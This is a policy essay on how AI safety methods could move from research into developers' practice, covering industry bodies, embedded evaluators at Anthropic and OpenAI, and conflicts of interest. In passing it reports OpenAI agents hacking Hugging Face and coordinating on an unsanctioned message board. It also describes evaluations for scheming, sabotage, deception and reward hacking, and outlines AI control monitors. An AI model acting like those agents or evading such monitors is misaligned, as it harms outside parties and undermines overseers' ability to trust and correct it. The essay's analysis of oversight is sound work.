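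The plaintiffs object to a private agreement among rivals. They accept that each company may slow down by itself and, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. The companies could reply that expressing support for a proposal isn't the same as agreeing to carry it out.

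The Forum isn't a defendant, and sharing a jailbreak is very different from agreeing to develop models more slowly. A joint test of the probe should also be fairly safe, because each company would remain free to release whatever it liked. The risk would grow if members promised one another to install the probe, because customers could complain that rivals had agreed to make their products more expensive. The 2025 version of Anthropic's classifiers increased computing costs by almost a quarter.

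The cautious approach would be for the Forum to share the evidence and for each company to decide separately whether to adopt a method. But companies would still have a commercial reason to avoid a costly one.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks between companies, but Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In June, Meserole had made a smaller request, for clear guidance on which security information companies may share under competition and export control law.

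Guidance is probably enough for what an intermediary does. The guidance could confirm that companies may test the same safeguard, compare error rates and share failures, as long as they don't discuss prices or release plans. An exemption would matter more for a joint promise to delay models or install a particular safeguard. It would also be riskier, since it could also protect companies that agreed to do as little as possible.

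### A second industry body

Three of the Forum's members (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) are planning another organisation, a standards body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed the work in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight.

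The planned standards authority is modeled on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a body that would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has announced what it could do to a company that broke its rules. FINRA works under a federal regulator that approves its rules, which gives it authority and some protection from competition law. The AI companies had wanted federal oversight too, but that plan stalled inside the Trump administration.

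The Forum's members disagree about the idea. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, the new body is meant to have more power to act than the Forum and may run tests itself. The summary also quotes doubts from someone who had worked with the Forum and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations mainly to answer public concern.

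If the new body takes over standards and testing, the Forum could concentrate on helping its members meet the standards. A standard for detecting deception, for example, would give six companies a reason to compare probes. But the same few experts might have to staff both organisations, and a dispute over the new body could make Meta less willing to cooperate in the Forum.

### Who should choose the problems?

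Critics of self-regulation say that companies benefit from rules they can easily meet. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. The Forum is open to this criticism because its members fund it and hold all the board seats. They could steer it away from methods that would delay a release, and nobody outside would know which proposals they had turned down. Their public reports could also make current practice look like best practice only because all six companies follow it.

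The Forum's defenders can reply that only its members know certain things, such as which jailbreaks are working this week or how often a monitor raises false alarms on real traffic. Companies might also refuse to share this information with a body that their critics helped to run. These are good reasons to let members control who sees their secrets, but much weaker reasons to let them alone decide which research deserves attention, because outside researchers know more about the methods that members have overlooked.

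SEMATECH's members controlled most of its work, but government funding came with an advisory council and reviews by Congress's auditors. Some smaller companies complained that the programme favoured bigger ones, and three founding members left in the early 1990s.

The Forum could give outsiders a say in what it tests without sharing members' confidential information. A panel of independent researchers could nominate a few methods each year, and members could either try each one or publish a reason for declining. The panel could do this without seeing any jailbreaks. To help it choose, members could publish a list of their unsolved problems, with the error rates and compute limits that a useful solution would have to meet.

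## Could dedicated nonprofits do it?

Nonprofits have recently gained the access that is hardest for an intermediary to get. In October 2026 a team from METR began working inside Anthropic, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. Nearly all of these teams are there to judge the risks of a developer's models and practices. The exception is the team from Goodfire, a company, not a nonprofit. Its main task is to help OpenAI's own researchers make models safer.

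### What the organisations do

METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SecureBio are mainly evaluators. METR tests what AI agents can do and reviews developers' own risk assessments. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers shared their most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. Each developer received a private report and decided which of its confidential information METR could include in the public one. Apollo Research tests models for scheming and sabotage, often before release, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Transluce studies behaviours such as deception and manipulation, and builds Docent, software for analysing what agents do. SecureBio works on biological risks and built the virology test that the Forum's fund supported.

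FAR.AI and Redwood Research also develop methods. FAR.AI works largely on how well models and their safeguards withstand attack. Redwood helped to develop AI control, which tries to prevent a model from doing harm even if it is scheming. In a simple version, a weaker but more trusted model reads the stronger model's work and passes the most suspicious parts to a person. Developers now run similar monitors on their own agents, but they may have come up with the idea independently.

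AVERI mostly promotes auditing. It describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited review of a system to continuous checks designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

Most of these organisations are nonprofits, but Apollo Research is hard to classify. Grants provided most of its money in 2024, yet it calls itself an "AI safety and model evaluation company" in a job advertisement and offers a tool called Watcher on its website. Goodfire is a startup with private investors, including Anthropic.

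### From a hack to a pledge

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and coordinated on a message board that OpenAI hadn't sanctioned. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood investigated, and published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to the Chinese outlet IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), the investigators went through thousands of log entries on laptops that OpenAI supplied.

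The incident strengthened the case for working inside developers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problem arose well before there was a finished model to test, so the usual test shortly before release couldn't have caught it.

Dario Amodei's September essay on slowing AI development proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the processes that train them (quoted at length in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Amodei committed Anthropic to giving this access whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman promised the same kind of access at OpenAI, and Elon Musk supported the proposal.

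Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture are also evaluators, and Anthropic was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face.

Anthropic doesn't pay METR for this work. IT之家 reports that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees and is funded by individuals, charities and government bodies such as UK AISI.

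A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Apollo will check whether training encouraged models to subvert their developer's controls, whether they have tried to do so in tests or during internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice the reasoning behind such an attempt. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It has also provisionally agreed to assess OpenAI's monitors again. Transluce will study how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

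In the table, the terms for METR at Anthropic come from Anthropic's announcement and from press reports, including EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). The terms for OpenAI come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the passages of OpenAI's announcement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). A dash means a figure is missing.

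| Team | Size | Length | Access | Main audience | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 6 | Ongoing, under the pledge | Roughly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team | The public | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | The public | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for confidential details to come out, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
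| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | — | Models' internals, which it analyses with its own platform | OpenAI's researchers | Will publish findings as the work progresses |
| METR at OpenAI | — | — | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | The public | Can publish once OpenAI has removed confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | — | 6 weeks | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | The public and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

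### Does OpenAI's access fall short?

Critics complain that this isn't what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow. Only two of the four groups seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks employees matter because they point out what evaluators are missing.

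Apollo's terms with OpenAI illustrate the problem. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

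Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, partly because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it falls short of the September promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention what Altman had said.

OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, and that it chose these because they matter most for checking important safety claims.

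These are decent reasons to start small. A company that has just had serious security incidents may want to learn how to host six outsiders before it gives them its internal messages. But the lack of standards didn't prevent Anthropic from giving METR broader access a month earlier, so it can't be the whole explanation. The critics are right about the first phase on any ordinary reading of "employee-like". Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, which will be a better test of whether OpenAI means to keep the promise.

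Even so, the terms are better than those OpenAI used to offer. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved assessors' publications, and its sample contract treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Apollo and Transluce now have explicit rights to tell readers how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions.

Anthropic's arrangement has critics too. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that its office is in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Such ties are a weakness in an auditor, but they would help an organisation trying to get a method into use, because its staff would hear about problems early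 and know whom to approach.

Access also depends on particular employees. Shortly before the November announcement, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to work openly with outside experts. They are not neutral about their own dismissal. Still, an intermediary that relied on one enthusiastic employee could suddenly lose access to a company, so it would need a written agreement with a senior executive and several contacts among the engineers who know the project.

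Some of OpenAI's restrictions would matter much less for translation than for an assessment. An evaluator has to look for things nobody mentioned, so losing access to Slack and casual conversations seriously limits an assessment. A team installing the university group's probe could manage with a few approved engineers, as long as they were the right ones. But the ban on publishing results about internal-only models would be a serious obstacle. If the probe failed on an internal-only model, the team couldn't publish the failure, and the university group might keep improving a design that no longer works.

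### Reporting risks and improving models

An assessment can change what a developer does. METR's earlier reviews found gaps, some of which developers then addressed. METR (2026) judged the evidence in one part of an Anthropic risk report inadequate, although it agreed with the conclusion. It expected Anthropic to revise the text. In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its own *How we detect frontier model misalignment*.

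In these cases, the outsiders found a gap and the developer decided how to fill it. For OpenAI's monitors, this was probably more useful than many new methods would have been.

Public reports can also have their main effect outside the developer. According to NPR, METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of new models led to calls for regulation. An evaluator can reasonably count that as a success even if no engineer at Anthropic changes anything.

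OpenAI's 2025 account describes an assessment that came closer to carrying research into practice. Before releasing the open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine its methods instead. Over several weeks, it shared results and training details and collected recommendations. The feedback changed the final training process, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

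This is unusually good evidence of adoption, but the reviewers were improving a test that OpenAI had designed, rather than bringing in a safeguard from elsewhere and making it work.

### Goodfire's unusual assignment

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by studying the numbers inside it. At OpenAI it will help to monitor training runs, find the causes of problems and improve alignment. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work, which makes it the closest of the five arrangements to what a Fraunhofer institute does.

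Goodfire had already tried this kind of work on an open model from Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle that publishes its models along with the data and software behind them. Goodfire studied Ai2's preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. It predicted how this training would change the model's behaviour and traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. It then tested targeted repairs, which kept the broader gains in ability.

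Few developers could find this out by reading a model's answers. If a model has started to flatter users, for instance, its developer might add more training against flattery without finding the examples that taught the model to flatter. Tracing the behaviour to the data gives engineers something specific to change. Goodfire's tools may work less well on a frontier model with far more training data, and OpenAI's process relies heavily on reinforcement learning. The collaboration is only weeks old, so there is no public record yet of a change it has caused.

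OpenAI evidently takes Goodfire's technology seriously. Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times over the summer while their staff were trying to understand the security breaches, and OpenAI explored buying the company, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways.

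The episode is encouraging because it suggests a developer will pay a lot for outside safety work that helps its own engineers. It also shows a risk in leaving translation to companies. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, it could have kept the team's best methods for itself. A nonprofit has no shareholders who could sell it, but a developer can still hire its staff one at a time. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni was a founding member of Apollo, and Wang led a team at UK AISI.

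Goodfire also isn't a general intermediary, because it brings its own techniques. It has no commercial reason to spend months on another group's method, particularly one that competes with its platform.

### What would a nonprofit for transfer add?

A nonprofit set up to move research into practice would be most useful for methods that no company sells. Data filtering, inoculation prompting and circuit breakers are all published methods that anyone can use, so a startup would struggle to make money from them. Developers' own teams have little reason to try the less obvious ones.

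With the university group's probe, for example, the nonprofit would first ask OpenAI what it would take for the company to use such a probe. OpenAI might say that it must catch at least half of the false statements, flag no more than one harmless answer in 10,000, and add almost no delay. The nonprofit's engineers, with the help of AI agents, would then try the probe on several open-weight models. If it flagged one harmless answer in 100 and they couldn't improve it, they would stop there, and nobody would have spent much time or money. If it passed, a small team would go into OpenAI and repeat the test on a current model.

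For that last stage, a nonprofit could use Goodfire's agreement as a precedent, because it clearly provides for reading a model's internals.

The team needed is also a realistic size. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, the same number that did the core research on Anthropic's 2026 filters.

At the end, the nonprofit would hand over the code and a test that OpenAI could rerun on its next model. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter for evaluators, alongside access (EconoTimes). The agreement should also commit OpenAI to publishing whether it adopted the probe and, if not, why, as it did for the recommendations on gpt-oss.

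Existing nonprofits could add a transfer team more quickly than a new organisation could earn developers' confidence. Redwood already designs methods for controlling untrusted models, and its people have worked with METR inside OpenAI. Researchers at FAR.AI know how filters fail. But researchers usually join these nonprofits to find new results, so a transfer team would need managers who promote people for successfully handing research over to developers, even when someone else wrote the paper.

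A simpler alternative is for embedded evaluators to suggest methods as they go. If Transluce finds that one of OpenAI's tests misses a type of deception, it could recommend a better test from the literature and try it on the models it can access, since its terms already let it use some of its own tools. This would require few extra resources, but six weeks is barely enough for the assessment itself, and evaluators will probably drop optional work first when time runs short.

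### Laws create work for evaluators

Legal rules increase the demand for evaluators' time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, says that qualified outside evaluators should test models that pose systemic risks. Exceptions apply, for example, if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has searched and can't find a suitable evaluator. California's 2025 law on frontier AI is weaker. It requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, how far outside evaluators were involved. The accord's deadlines for hiring auditors add to this demand.

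Neither the code nor the California law requires a developer to try safety methods from elsewhere. The code calls for suitable safeguards, such as filtering training data, but a developer can comply with both the code and the law using only its own methods, provided that it assesses and manages its risks properly.

This affects staffing as well as incentives. METR, Apollo and Transluce employ many of the people who could do translation, and each new assessment requirement gives them another reason to do assessments instead. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) already raises the concern that evaluators may get too few resources, or that their findings may carry too little weight in decisions about frontier development.

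Lawmakers could create some demand for moving safety research into practice without choosing the methods themselves. They could require a developer that reports a serious weakness to name the published remedies it considered and describe the results of any it tried. Some responses would probably be boilerplate, but a public answer such as "we tried circuit breakers and they made the model worse at chemistry" would save other companies time and help the method's inventors see what to fix.

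### Who would pay?

A small transfer team would not be very expensive. Anthropic's advertised salaries commonly started at $300,000 a year. At that salary, seven engineers would earn $2.1 million a year, or $10.5 million over five years. Benefits, managers, offices and computing power might double that to around $21 million, somewhat more than the $17 million grant METR received in 2024.

Donors are the most likely source of funding. They already support most of the nonprofits described here, and they can fund methods that bring a developer no profit. But they may find this work less attractive than research. Research produces a paper that a foundation can show its board, while a successful handover may consist of a setting in a training process that the developer would rather not discuss. Donors could deal with this by making part of a grant depend on a developer's written statement that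 it tried the method.

Developers could pay the nonprofit, as German firms pay Fraunhofer, but the fees would create a conflict of interest if it also did assessments. METR avoids this problem by refusing such payments.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing power and provides devices and a workspace. A transfer nonprofit could accept the same support, along with the time of a few engineers. A company that lends two engineers for four months has given up something valuable, so it is more likely to want the method. The nonprofit's salaries would still not depend on the outcome.

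Governments could contribute too. UK AISI, which helps fund METR, could set aside a tenth of the Alignment Project's £27 million for engineering work after research is published. That would pay a small team for about a year.

### A team with an end date

A focused research organisation would suit some of this work. It is a nonprofit startup that gets tens of millions of dollars and roughly five years to build one thing that is too large for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a company. It then closes or hands over what it has built. The best-known example in computing is the Lean Focused Research Organization, founded in 2023, which develops Lean, software for checking mathematical proofs. Google DeepMind has used Lean to train AI systems that prove theorems, so such a nonprofit can produce something a frontier developer wants to use.

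*The Great Refactor* (2025), written by Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes using this model for AI security. A focused research organisation would spend about $100 million using AI to rewrite important open-source software in a safer programming language. This would make the world's software harder to attack, including any that AI developers use, but it wouldn't bring alignment methods into their training.

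A nonprofit for safety methods would need a similarly concrete goal, such as building an open-source toolkit for probes that works with the main systems for running large models, handles million-token inputs, and includes tests that developers can run privately. A goal like "help developers adopt research" is too vague to finish in five years.

A deadline would stop the team from drifting back into ordinary research, and donors might prefer a project with an end to another permanent organisation. But safety methods need new validation whenever the models change, and the models will keep changing after the project's five years are over. Before the project started, its funders would need to find someone to maintain the toolkit afterwards and at least one developer willing to include it in routine tests.

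## Would rival developers trust a body that both helps and assesses them?

A developer has to trust an intermediary not to pass its secrets to rivals. If the intermediary also assesses developers, the public has to trust that nobody has bought its findings, and politicians have to trust that it doesn't serve a faction. Steps that build one kind of trust can damage another. For example, if the intermediary hires a developer's former employees, the developer may confide in them willingly, but the public may doubt that they will criticise their old company.

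### One team, two rivals

Suppose a nonprofit agrees to install the university group's probe at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's engineers would learn where in the model the probe works best, how the company spreads the model over its chips and how many false alarms its reviewers can handle. They would probably also learn things they didn't need to know, such as when the next model is due and what the existing monitors keep missing.

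They could leak some of this without meaning to. An engineer who arrives at Anthropic and suggests starting two thirds of the way through the model, because "that usually works", has passed on something about OpenAI's model. Advising against an idea can reveal as much, since Anthropic may infer that OpenAI tried it and failed. The nonprofit's shared tests could also reveal a developer's plans. If it suddenly added tests for agents that work alone for a month, Anthropic might guess that OpenAI was about to release one.

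Using separate teams would prevent most of these leaks, but it would take twice as many engineers. The team at Anthropic would also have to rediscover what the other team already knew, which defeats much of the purpose of an intermediary. The teams could instead share a written list of lessons that OpenAI has checked. OpenAI might remove the best place to attach the probe but keep a warning to test the probe on million-token prompts. Google published a similar warning about its own probes, so companies evidently don't treat all such knowledge as secret.

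Working on site keeps model weights and transcripts in the developer's building, but people can still remember what they saw. The developer can also screen the people it lets in. Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI must approve each member of the embedded team and can check for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Requiring approval is reasonable for a team that installs a probe but riskier for an assessment, because a developer could use it to keep out its sharpest critics.

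Cooling-off periods help protect the secrets engineers remember, because developers replace their models so often that much of what an engineer knows about one will be out of date after six months. A clever training method may stay valuable for years, though. If engineers earning $300,000 a year did nothing during a six-month wait, it would cost $150,000 per engineer, but they could spend the time testing methods on open-weight models. OpenAI has included cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest in its protocols for embedded assessments.

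Redaction can keep a weakness in OpenAI's monitors out of a public report, but it can't stop someone who knows about the weakness from mentioning it in a conversation at Anthropic.

Fraunhofer deals with similar problems through its contracts. It keeps clients' information confidential, and it typically owns the inventions its researchers make and licenses them to the client, sometimes exclusively for the client's field. A laser institute can give a carmaker the sole right to use a technique for welding car bodies and still offer it to a maker of medical devices. AI developers are all in the same field, so an exclusive licence for one would shut out the other developers the intermediary wants to reach. The intermediary's contracts would have to let it reuse improvements to the safety method everywhere, while information about a developer's model stayed with that developer. The intermediary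 and the developer would still argue about improvements that only make sense to someone who knows how the model works.

Rival developers already share some outside helpers. UK AISI and CAISI have tested safeguards at both OpenAI and Anthropic by attacking them, and METR has agreements with both companies. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, as *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out, yet OpenAI has since let Goodfire study the internals of its models. It is unclear whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any influence over Goodfire. But the investment was public, so OpenAI presumably knew about it and judged the risk acceptable. Developers seem willing to trust a rival's partner when they can supervise the work and badly want the help.

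### The dismissals at OpenAI

A developer's own employees can also disclose its secrets, since they have to decide how much to tell the outsiders they work with. On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

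Korbak, METR's contact during the Hugging Face investigation, says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him "because of the way I communicated with METR". Korbak and colleagues write in their letter that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its policies during it. They say Korbak made every effort to follow the policies as they stood at the time.

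The other two cases seem to have been different. Balesni had been working with people outside OpenAI on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and she says she asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

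OpenAI disputes their account. On 9 October it said that the three had violated clear policies and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it didn't link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The two sides mostly disagree about whether OpenAI's rules were as clear as it says, and outsiders can't tell because OpenAI hasn't published the specific violations.

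The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR, but in November OpenAI announced new assessments with METR. The access was narrower than Sam Altman had promised, though it is unclear whether the dispute contributed to this.

The researchers also worry that their former colleagues are now afraid to talk, and an intermediary would have to take this seriously. A team installing a probe might ask a developer's engineers dozens of small questions a day, such as why a log looks odd or whether a setting has changed. Engineers who could lose their jobs over a careless answer will probably say as little as possible. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how its employees may work with outside safety organisations. An intermediary could write such rules into its contract, listing what staff may discuss freely and naming someone to decide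 doubtful cases within a day. Unlike METR's investigation, which followed an emergency, a project to install a safety method can wait until the rules are ready.

### Can the same people help and judge?

There is an argument that one body can't both help developers and assess them well. To get a method adopted, an intermediary has to work closely with a developer's engineers and keep their goodwill, and often the developer pays for the work. An assessor has to be willing to publish findings that the developer dislikes. A body that depends on the developer's money or goodwill has a reason to soften those findings. If it also helped build the safeguard it is assessing, it has another reason to find that it works.

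Assessors need less distance from developers than the argument implies. Embedded assessors already work closely with a developer's engineers, but they do need distance from its money, its job offers and its control over what they publish. Translating research into practice doesn't require payment from developers either, since donors could cover a nonprofit's salaries.

The government institutes' work on safeguards is decent evidence that one body can both help developers and assess them. UK AISI helped OpenAI strengthen its safeguards and still published a technique for breaking the best-defended systems. But the institute was unusually well placed to do both, because taxpayers fund it and OpenAI had designed the fixes itself.

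People would find it much harder to judge a method they had installed themselves. A team that had spent six months getting the probe to work would hate to report that it fails, even if no money depended on the answer. Apollo Research may be close to this position in its current pilot at OpenAI, because it worked on the company's anti-scheming training in 2025. If OpenAI has used that training in later models, which isn't established, Apollo would partly be judging a method it helped to develop.

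### What the evaluators' own rules allow

In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Under the forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), frontier developers shouldn't own or govern the organisations they embed, or have other significant business with them. Evaluators shouldn't accept payment that depends on what they find. They should control their own reports and have funding they can count on even if their conclusions are unflattering.

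These conditions would rule out a Fraunhofer-style intermediary as an embedded evaluator for its own clients. If it charged OpenAI a substantial fee to install a probe, it would have other commercial business with the company. An intermediary that worked for free would meet the conditions. The signatories also want evaluators to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest, but they don't mention evaluators who assess a method they helped to install. The letter should cover this case, because the conflict exists even if the intermediary charges nothing.

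The AI Evaluator Forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, which Bak-Coleman criticises for its loopholes. Its checklist covers evaluators who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not someone who left the company last month or is discussing a job there. In METR's disclosures for its November assessment of Anthropic, Bak-Coleman found that the answer to the employment question was "No" even though one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors to consider competing interests from the previous 48 months.

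A job offer from a developer causes more trouble when it goes to an assessor than when it goes to an engineer. OpenAI could hire the engineer who had installed the probe to maintain it, and the intermediary might count this as a successful handover. But if it hired the person who had just declared the probe safe to rely on, readers would have reason to doubt the report. An organisation that does both jobs would need a stricter rule about joining developers for its assessors than for its engineers, and it couldn't let people move freely between the two groups.

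Evaluators also disagree about whether developers should pay for assessments. METR refuses companies' money. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, and Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay the market rate. It won't accept fees that depend on the outcome, or grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Anyone with a financial interest in a company has to stay out of that company's evaluation. Paying clients make Apollo less dependent on a few donors, but a client who dislikes a report can still choose not to hire Apollo again.

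Apollo has a further possible conflict because it sells a monitoring product, Watcher. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (Jotautaitė, 2026), written for Apollo, proposes six claims that evaluators should test to find out whether a developer's monitors would catch a rogue agent. Apollo advertises Watcher on the same page. If Apollo found a developer's monitors weak, it might gain a customer. There is no public sign that this has happened, and expertise in building monitors is useful for testing them. But Apollo could easily remove the doubt by promising not to sell Watcher to any developer whose monitors it assesses.

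Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* offers a better way to separate help from judgement. Apollo wants developers to state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. OpenAI might state how many false statements the probe catches and how often it raises a false alarm. The intermediary could help write that claim before the probe went live, and someone else could test it. With the numbers fixed beforehand, a friendly assessor would have less room to call a disappointing result a success.

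However, developers can leave things out of their claims. OpenAI, for example, might make no claim about what happens when it trains a model against the probe. An assessor should therefore be free to test things the developer has made no claim about.

Four days after the letter, OpenAI published its own principles for assessors, which also rely on claims that evidence can test (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI expects several assessors to examine different parts of its safety cases, according to their expertise. One question is whether its training methods reward deception or reward hacking. Assessors should be able to challenge OpenAI's assumptions and reach their own conclusions, but developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions.

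The time a developer gets to fix a weakness before an assessor publishes it is a good opportunity to bring safety research into practice. Software companies commonly get a similar delay before outsiders publish a security flaw, and the person who found the flaw often suggests a fix. An assessor could likewise suggest a published method that addresses the weakness, or bring in an intermediary that knows how to implement it. If the assessor implements the method itself, a different organisation should check the result.

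### Three ways to handle the conflict

Lawmakers have sometimes required different companies to do the helping and the assessing. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling certain other services to the listed companies they audit, including the design of accounting systems that the auditors would later have to check. Companies still pay their auditors, so the ban removed only part of the conflict of interest.

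For AI safety, having one body help developers and another assess them would give the public the clearest assurance. It would also be expensive, because each body would need its own agreements with developers and its own staff, and few people are qualified for either job. The intermediary might not learn of weaknesses the assessor found unless the developer allowed the assessor to share them.

A paid intermediary might also have to avoid assessing its clients' rivals. If OpenAI paid it millions of dollars a year, Anthropic could suspect it of being harsh to please OpenAI. To handle this kind of conflict, two American heart associations let someone with ties to the maker of a competing drug join a panel's discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected, a rule Bak-Coleman contrasts with AEF-1. Frontier developers are few and all rivals, so an intermediary that charged even one of them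 could hardly assess any of them.

One organisation could instead keep its helpers and assessors in separate teams. Investment banks once relied on such barriers between their bankers and the analysts who advised investors on which shares to buy, but the analysts still knew what advice their employers wanted. In 2003, ten Wall Street firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges that the analysts' advice had been too favourable to companies whose business the bankers were seeking.

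Separating helpers from assessors within one organisation therefore protects developers' secrets better than it protects the assessors' independence. The helpers can keep OpenAI's training methods from the assessors by using different computers and offices. But both teams share a chief executive, who would still worry about losing OpenAI as a client. Internal separation makes more sense if the organisation takes no money from developers and never assesses a method its own engineers installed.

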